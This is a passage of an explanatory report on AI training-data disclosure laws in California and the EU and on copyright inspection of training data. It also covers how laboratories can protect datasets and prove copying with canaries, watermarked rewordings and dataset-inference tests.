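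Judge Bernal found the trade secret claim too abstract. xAI had explained why datasets matter to AI developers in general and why developers hide them. It had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods differed from those of its competitors, so the judge could not tell whether a summary would expose a secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that xAI probably has valuable secrets about choosing and using data, but that a high-level summary might not reveal them. For example, a developer that had invented a new filtering rule could say that it filtered its data for quality without describing the rule.

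xAI could reply that it can't describe a secret in court without endangering it. But it could have filed, under seal, a draft of the summary it thought the law required and marked the sentences that would help OpenAI.

Bernal refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which is emergency relief, and decided only that xAI had not met the standard for it. The order was not a final judgment on the law, so xAI could still win the case with better evidence.

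In May xAI asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the order, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The judges heard the appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and it seems not to have published one by early December. Bernal has paused his own case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries. A win for xAI on appeal would bring only temporary relief.

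Forrest's question concerns the strongest part of xAI's case. The vague summaries already online make it hard to argue that compliance has destroyed any trade secrets. But the statute's list of twelve points begins with "including, but not limited to", so the state could later ask for more.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must fill in.

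The required detail depends on the source. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For websites they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. But developers that license archives from their owners must disclose only that they have such deals and what types of data the deals cover. Developers must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

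The Commission presents these differences as its way of protecting trade secrets. The form asks developers to place the total amount of each type of data in one of three bands, but doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal material, but they don't have to describe how they select data to make a model more capable.

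The bands are too wide for a rival to learn much from them. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 summaries and finds six in the top band, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) show how laboratories answer the more specific questions on these forms.

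| Question | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | None named |
| Most heavily crawled domains | Types of site, no names | Nearly the same types, no names |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Models used for synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Grok and unnamed internal models |
| Data made by people | Examples of real professional work | Data for "a wide variety of tasks" |

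OpenAI's mention of Common Crawl is slightly informative. If the company applied the 3% rule correctly, no other public collection supplied more than 3% of its public text, so it probably makes little use of open corpora such as Dolma 3. OpenAI also used public image datasets but named none. Under the 3% rule, it could do so only if it used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each total only 99%. The same arithmetic applies to xAI's public text, but it seems more likely that both companies left the answer incomplete.

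The missing domain names are a bigger gap. If Meta scraped 6 million sites, as whistleblowers claimed, a complete answer would include about 600,000 names, six times as many as the leaked list. Instead of domain names, OpenAI and xAI give the same types of site in the same order, from academic and patent databases to regional portals, so a rival can't learn either company's choices from these descriptions.

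The crawling period in OpenAI's European form begins more than two years before the company existed, but according to its California summary, it started collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but the form includes no explanation.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the form. If a company ignores a request, the office can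 send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

The EU does not seem to have fined anyone over a training summary by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the EU to use its full powers under the Act, including fines and removal from the market.

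Models on the market before August 2, 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027. Maynard found in mid-2026 that Anthropic and Mistral had not used the template and described their data only in a paragraph or so of their model documentation. The later deadline doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't use the template for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

The AI Office also has to decide what counts as an adequate summary. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or photograph is in the data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) offers a framework for judging the summaries, which could help outsiders show that one is inadequate.

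### Inspection in copyright lawsuits

A plaintiff in a copyright case can demand to see the training data, because it may be the only direct proof that the developer copied a particular work. Courts normally allow this under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it.

In September 2024, OpenAI agreed on rules for inspecting its training data with a group of authors who were suing it, including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data on a secured computer with no internet connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside, and they could not copy any of the data into their notes.

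In The New York Times's separate case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) so that the newspaper's experts could search the training data for its articles. By late November 2024, the Times and another newspaper publisher had spent more than 150 hours searching. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or many of the file names, so the experts had to repeat much of the work. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

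An expert who inspects training data for a lawsuit can see far more than any public summary reveals. The expert can't take the corpus away but can remember parts of how it was made. Protective orders therefore commonly let the developer object to an expert who has worked for a competitor. They also forbid using the information for anything but the case.

Lawsuits can also make sources public. Litigation revealed that Anthropic had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and Johnston notes that the company's summary under California's AB 2013 mentions neither. Lawsuits are a much bigger threat than AB 2013 to a developer that wants to hide its sources.

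### Who benefits from secrecy

Developers argue that their data sources and the proportions they mix them in are what a rival wants. In its reply brief, xAI says that even a partial account could show competitors what data to collect. Supporters of disclosure compare a summary to the ingredient list on a food label, which helps buyers without revealing how the food is made. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting California, argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about how AI systems work. Supporters also say that secrecy hides unlawful data collection.

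The two sides often discuss different information. The table separates the records from the recipe and from the instructions to raters and other data workers.

| | AB 2013 | EU template | Court inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Sources, types, rough number | Large public datasets, main domains | The files, under restrictions |
| Recipe | Whether and why the developer processed the data | Broad size bands, no exact mix | If relevant to the case |
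| Instructions | Types of labels | A general description of data made by people | If relevant to the case |

Developers have the strongest argument for protecting the recipe, but neither law requires them to publish a table of proportions. A list of sources alone is worth less, though it could be valuable if it named a supplier nobody else knew about. The EU template lets developers keep those names secret, while AB 2013 requires them to disclose "sources or owners" and makes no such exception. Supplier names therefore give xAI its best chance of identifying an actual secret.

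The comparison with food labels is of limited help to California. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish them. The court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. AB 2013 does not require quantities by source, which makes it easier to defend but less informative to the public. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that the law was meant to let consumers compare systems. The current summaries are as general as a food label that lists only "natural flavours", so consumers could not use them to choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

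Supporters have a stronger case about unlawful collection, but that case requires information about individual records. Neither law requires a developer to tell a novelist whether a particular novel is in the corpus. The Commission only recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given site. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative asked California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

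The laws barely cover the instructions, such as any rules for raters on judging political answers, even though outside scrutiny of a model's behaviour depends more on these than on what the laws do cover.

The AI Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they filtered it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Officials must keep it confidential. This would let regulators check how a dataset was made without revealing it to rivals, but it would also create another copy that could be stolen.

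Developers could tell individual copyright owners whether their work was used while revealing few secrets. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that one novel is in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It could rebuild a list of sources by asking about millions of works, but a developer could prevent that by answering only people who prove they own the work. Developers would probably still object, because a truthful "yes" could give an owner the evidence needed to sue.

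## Protecting datasets and proving they were copied

A laboratory can't count on undoing a theft in court, because nobody can reliably remove data from a model that has trained on it. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), an article by two intellectual-property specialists at the law firm Venable, notes that researchers have sometimes recovered part of what a model had supposedly "unlearned". It also cites *Waymo v. Uber*, in which the court treated the mixing of Waymo's self-driving designs into Uber's engineering work as irreparable harm. Prevention is therefore important, but every protective measure slows research or makes the data worse, and few prevent more than one kind of loss.

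### Measures for each route of loss

The basic measures against theft by employees are to restrict access and record every copy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a strict form of this for model parameters. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A laboratory could protect a folder of demonstrations in the same way, but this would take more staff time, because data researchers read and change training examples all day. If 50 researchers each needed four approvals a day, and each approval took five minutes from each of two people, the laboratory would lose about 33 working hours daily. It would lose less time if it let researchers read samples freely and required approval only to export a whole set.

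Restricting knowledge is more burdensome than restricting files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes an imaginary data researcher, Dr Chen, who wants to know how another team's training method depends on the mix of data. With no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of the report's five security levels, Chen's manager has to ask the other team, which sends only a summary. At the third, someone cleared to see the method writes a summary that doesn't reveal it, and software logs the transfer. At the fifth, two researchers write the summary in a secure facility, a security officer reviews it, and staff take it out of the facility on a storage device.

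The RAND team didn't measure these delays. It expects staff to notice the constraints at the third level, and it expects the fourth and fifth levels to change how the whole organisation works. Chen also has to choose data with less information than she would otherwise have, so her choices may be worse. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on the burdens of the higher levels but disagreed about whether the protection justified them.

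To guard against theft by contractors, a laboratory can split a project between groups and hide the client's name. Splitting limits how many records one person can leak, but the groups will interpret the guidelines differently unless someone compares their work. If five groups divide up a set of answers but all rate the same 5% of it as a check, the laboratory pays for 20% more ratings. Hiding the client's name makes it harder for raters to judge what suits the product's users, and it may not work, since experienced raters can often guess which company's model wrote an answer.

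A customer can also audit its vendor, for example by checking who has access to shared storage and whether the vendor deletes old projects. Such an audit might have reduced the damage from the Mercor breach, but it would be unlikely to have caught a malicious package that was online for only hours. RAND's third level includes a measure that would have helped more, which is to install only reviewed versions of outside software. A vendor that waited a week before each update would have avoided the bad LiteLLM release. The disadvantage is that genuine security fixes also arrive a week late, unless the vendor makes exceptions for them.

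Contractors and employees also give data away by pasting it into AI tools. According to a survey cited in the Bloomberg Government article, about four in ten employees have entered sensitive workplace information into such tools without permission. A vendor can ban outside tools or buy licences that bar the AI company from training on what the vendor's workers enter. A ban is cheaper but hard to enforce when people work at home.

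Limits on transfer speed protect pretraining corpora better than smaller datasets. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model parameters, so that stealing such large files would take a long time. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 207 days to copy OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, but only 69 minutes to copy its SFT set and less than a second to copy a one-megabyte table of proportions. Stretching the theft of the SFT set to a full day would require a limit of about half a megabit per second, which is too slow for most ordinary work. Corpora also have to move between data centres, and a thief could use any exception made for these transfers.

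Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce its training data. For web text this has little downside, because developers already do it to improve quality, although an aggressive filter may also delete useful variations on a problem. For demonstrations, avoiding repetition can make the model much worse. The models that Kopiczko and colleagues tested did much better when they were trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples than when they saw a larger set once. A developer would probably do better to repeat its best examples and block outputs that closely match them.

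### What security frameworks say about data

Published security frameworks cover datasets in much less depth than model parameters, or weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection for weights but excludes the confidentiality of training data from its scope, partly because developers often collect that data from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, and so have less exclusive control over it. This reasoning applies to most of a pretraining corpus, but not to demonstrations and practice tasks that a laboratory commissioned for its own use.

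The 2026 RAND report fills part of the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover know-how, including new methods of cleaning or curating data, so their measures apply to a data recipe. But they exclude "raw datasets" and don't explain where a finished set of demonstrations belongs. Their examples of vendors with access to sensitive information include cloud providers, chat tools and consultants but leave out the companies that write training data, even though the report came out almost four months after the Mercor breach.

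Anthropic's published rules are similar. The 2025 standard covers parameters and leaves other intellectual property to the company's general security programme. The page where Anthropic (2023) records changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to covering data. Plans added there in October 2024 mention separate permissions for training techniques and monitoring of access to "high value IP", but they don't name datasets. In May 2025 the company also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, although an engineer with broad access is best placed to take a whole post-training set.

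Even so, Anthropic may well have strict, unpublished internal rules for protecting its datasets. The public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits passages that would reveal intellectual property or help an attacker.

The emphasis on parameters also makes sense for public safety. Someone who steals a dangerous model can run it immediately without its safeguards, while someone who steals a dataset still has to train a model. But the protections for parameters don't carry over well to datasets. RAND's earlier report assumes that a frontier model is hard to copy unnoticed because it occupies terabytes, and a post-training set can be a thousand times smaller. The controls that RAND proposes for know-how would probably suit such a set better. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends that policymakers consider every kind of data used in AI and tailor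 protection to each.

### Canaries and personalised copies

Some thefts will succeed, and the owner then needs evidence that a rival trained on the data. The owner can prepare by planting canaries, which are unique records that nobody would write by chance. For example, the owner might add an invented invoice with a random ten-digit reference number. A model that has never seen the invoice has a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing the number correctly on one attempt.

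A model may also have learned the number too weakly to write it out. The owner can then generate 999 other random numbers and compare the probabilities the model gives to all 1,000. If the model never saw the invoice, the real number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability.

Canaries have to be rare and inconspicuous. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) object in *STAMP Your Content* that inserting random sequences or lookalike characters makes text harder for machines to read and index. A few dozen such records would do no noticeable harm to a set of 939,000, but a filter for strange text could find them. A canary that appears only once may also leave no measurable trace in the model. If the owner repeats it to strengthen the trace, the thief may undo the repetition by removing duplicates.

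Personalised copies can show who leaked a document. RAND includes both personalised copies and deliberately altered "canary traps" at its fourth level. If rating guidelines contain ten places where either of two phrases would do, the owner can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, enough to give each of 1,000 contractors a unique one. A published extract identifies the contractor only if it includes enough of those places. Two contractors who compare their copies can find the differences, and a journalist who paraphrases the document removes them.

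The variations also must not affect the work. One of RAND's examples is a slightly altered training recipe, which could easily lead an honest employee to run an expensive experiment with the wrong settings. Rewording a phrase such as "a serious factual error" without changing its meaning is much safer.

### A test with 20 records

An owner can test a suspect model for copying without planting strange text in the dataset. The owner prepares two equivalent wordings of, say, 20 ordinary records. For each record, the owner tosses a coin to choose which wording goes in the dataset and keeps the other private. If a rival later releases a suspicious model, the owner checks which wording of each record the model gives a higher probability.

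A model that never saw the dataset still prefers one wording in each pair, but its preferences have no connection with the coin tosses. It should agree with about ten of them. The number of ways to get exactly 18 matches is 190, the number for 19 is 20, and there is one way to get all 20. The chance of 18 or more is therefore

$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = \frac{211}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0002$$

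or about 1 in 5,000. A result like that would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the chosen versions.

The calculation depends on how the owner ran the test:

- The owner made a fair and independent choice for each record. Because the choice was random, the calculation holds even if a model naturally prefers one wording. Equivalent wordings matter for a different reason, which is that a strong natural preference could hide the effect of training.
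- The unchosen wordings stayed private. A thief who took both versions could train on both, so the owner should store them separately, perhaps with an outside lawyer.
- The owner fixed the records, the measure of preference and the threshold of 18 before looking at the model. An owner who tries 100 models has about a 2% chance that at least one innocent model passes.
- The owner can prove which wordings it chose. It can do this by giving a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of the list on the day it makes the dataset.

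The figure of 0.0002 is the chance that a model not trained on the stolen set would produce such a result, which is different from the chance that this model was not trained on it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 models tested had been trained on the stolen set, and that the test always detected it. The test would flag that model and, on average, 0.2 of the other 999, so about 83% of flagged models would have been trained on the set. Other evidence, such as a suspicious download by a departing employee, would make the same result much more convincing.

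Twenty records are enough only if training leaves a strong preference. If a model trained on the copied data favors the chosen wording in 70% of pairs, it reaches 18 matches in only 3.5% of tests. With 200 records and a threshold of 126, which is about as strict, the owner would detect it more than 98% of the time. Preparing 200 pairs isn't expensive. If a model writes the second wordings, having an expert spend five minutes checking each one costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

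### Watermarked rewordings

Rastogi and colleagues built a more sensitive version of this test, which measures how strong each preference is as well as its direction. They designed it for authors and benchmark makers who publish their work, but a laboratory could use it on private data. A language model rewords each document several times. The owner releases one version and keeps the rest.

Each rewording carries a watermark. To choose each word, the program uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two groups, then makes the words in one group slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but each key leaves its own pattern of word choices. The watermark also makes the text a little less predictable, so a model is more likely to memorise it.

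The test uses perplexity, a number that is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. For each document *i*, the owner subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the released one. If the average difference over *n* documents is $\bar d$ and its standard deviation is *s*, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

If the average difference over 100 documents is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 1, then *t* is −3. Chance alone would produce a value of −3 or lower in about 0.2% of tests.

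To test this, the team continued training Pythia, an older open model with a billion parameters, on 6.7 billion tokens of text that included reworded questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The table gives p-values, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if the model had not trained on the questions. Researchers commonly count a value below 0.05 as a detection.

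| Benchmark | Full method | Without watermarks | PaCoST | Dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |
| ARC-C | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.00070 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The full method detected all four benchmarks easily. PaCoST, an earlier test that compares original questions with rewordings, detected one. Dataset inference, which compares the suspect set with similar unseen data, detected two.

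The team also ran 12 checks for false alarms. Six used a model that had not trained on the marked material, and six used unseen documents watermarked with the same key as the training data. The lowest p-value was 0.07, so none counted as a detection. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still pass all 12 checks about half the time, but the team found no false alarms on other models either.

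These results come from a small model trained on a few billion tokens that included the questions. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, a benchmark of the same size would be thousands of times more diluted, and the method might well miss it. A stolen set of demonstrations should be easier to detect, because a rival would use it late in training and probably repeat it. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a frontier model.

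Watermarking has a drawback for expert data, because the released version is a model's rewording of what the expert wrote. Rastogi and colleagues found in automatic and human evaluations that the rewordings kept their quality. But a single changed term can alter the meaning of a legal clause, so a laboratory would do better to watermark a few hundred records that an expert can check than the whole set.

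### Tests for data without marks

Most existing datasets contain no deliberate marks. The simplest way to detect copying without them is a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether it trained on a particular record. Rastogi and colleagues tried five such tests on their Pythia model. All five scored about 0.5 on every benchmark, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

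Dataset inference combines weak signals from many records. It compares the model's behaviour on the suspect set with its behaviour on a second set that was certainly not in its training data. The two sets must be alike in every other respect, and many tests fail because they are not. If the suspect records are from 2023 and the comparison records from 2026, a model that wasn't trained on the suspect records may still predict them better because its training data contains more about 2023.

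Much smaller differences can cause false alarms. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) examined blog posts, whose topics and vocabulary vary from post to post. This variation alone changed a model's perplexity enough for dataset inference to falsely indicate that the model had trained on the posts. The paper proposed having a language model generate comparison text in the style of the suspect set, then correcting for the remaining difference between real and generated text.

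That remedy seems to need a lot of data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested it on sets the size of ordinary benchmarks, and it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases, fewer than expected by chance. It missed nearly every set that the models had trained on. A classifier could easily tell the real text from the generated text, and that difference hid any sign of training. The difference largely disappeared when the generator was trained on nearly all of a much larger collection. The method might therefore work for hundreds of thousands of demonstrations but fail for a few hundred practice tasks.

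A laboratory that commissions its own data can build a better comparison set than generated text. It can order 2,100 tasks, choose 100 at random, and never train on them or show them to anyone outside. Those 100 then have the same authors, dates and style as the other 2,000. At $200 to $2,000 a task, the comparison set costs $20,000 to $200,000. It makes false alarms less likely, but the test may still miss a theft, as it missed two of the four benchmarks in the table even with well-matched comparison questions.

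### Rewriting, filtering and closed models

A thief who suspects that a dataset is marked can have a model rewrite it, which may remove both the chosen wordings and the watermarks. At $15 per million tokens, rewriting all 1.3 billion tokens of OLMo 2's SFT set would cost only about $20,000.

The owner can respond by marking the content as well as the wording. Many practice tasks are about invented companies, so the owner can choose some details at random, such as whether a company began in 1987 or 1991, or which of two suppliers it uses. A rewrite has to preserve these details to keep the emails, spreadsheets and answers consistent. The thief could have a model change them too, but every change risks breaking a task.

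Ordinary-looking marked records are harder for a thief to filter out than canaries. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could not distinguish rewordings made with different keys, but it could usually distinguish human writing from a model's rewording. A thief might therefore find the marked records if people wrote everything else in the set. The owner could avoid this by having experts write both versions, but that would cost more.

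Companies behind closed models also may not reveal the probabilities that these tests need. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial solution that needs only the model's written output. The dataset's owner fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset. Because models gradually forget some of their training data, the model's answers should change more if it is relearning the dataset than if the material is new. The method works only if the rival lets customers fine-tune its model.

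The experiments used old open models and 1,000 records at a time. At a threshold of 0.1, the method gave one false alarm on each of two small GPT-Neo models and none on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. It also failed to detect some of the data smaller models had trained on. A threshold of 0.1 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, so a positive result would justify further investigation but not a public accusation.

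The owner could also prompt a closed model many times with the beginning of a marked record and count how often it continues with the chosen detail. In a lawsuit, a court could order the rival to provide the probabilities or let an expert search its training files. The search would be better evidence than any statistical test, but the lawsuit would first have to reach the stage where a court orders one.

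### Showing how the rival got the data

A positive test shows that a model learned from the marked records, but it doesn't prove that the developer stole them. The developer may have bought them from a vendor in good faith, or collected them from a website where someone else had posted them. Distillation could also explain the result, because the owner's model can repeat its training data in its answers, as Barbero and colleagues note. Some marked details could therefore reach the developer without anyone copying a file.

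Marking each recipient's copy differently can help narrow down the source of copied data. Suppose a vendor sells the same tasks to five laboratories and makes a separate set of 20 random choices for each. If a suspect model matches 18 of the choices in one laboratory's copy, it should match only about ten in each of the others. That laboratory's copy is then probably the source, although the vendor also had it and could be responsible.

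The owner can rule out distillation by keeping some marked records in the stored files but skipping them in its own training. A rival then can't get those records from the owner's model, because the model never learned them. Skipping 20 tasks at $2,000 each would mean giving up at most $40,000 worth of training material. The list of skipped records must be stored well away from the dataset, since an engineer who copied both could delete the marked records.

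Access logs can then connect the copy to a person. A positive test on skipped records could provide the evidence of use that xAI lacked in its suit against OpenAI, and might persuade a judge to let the owner examine how the rival got the records.
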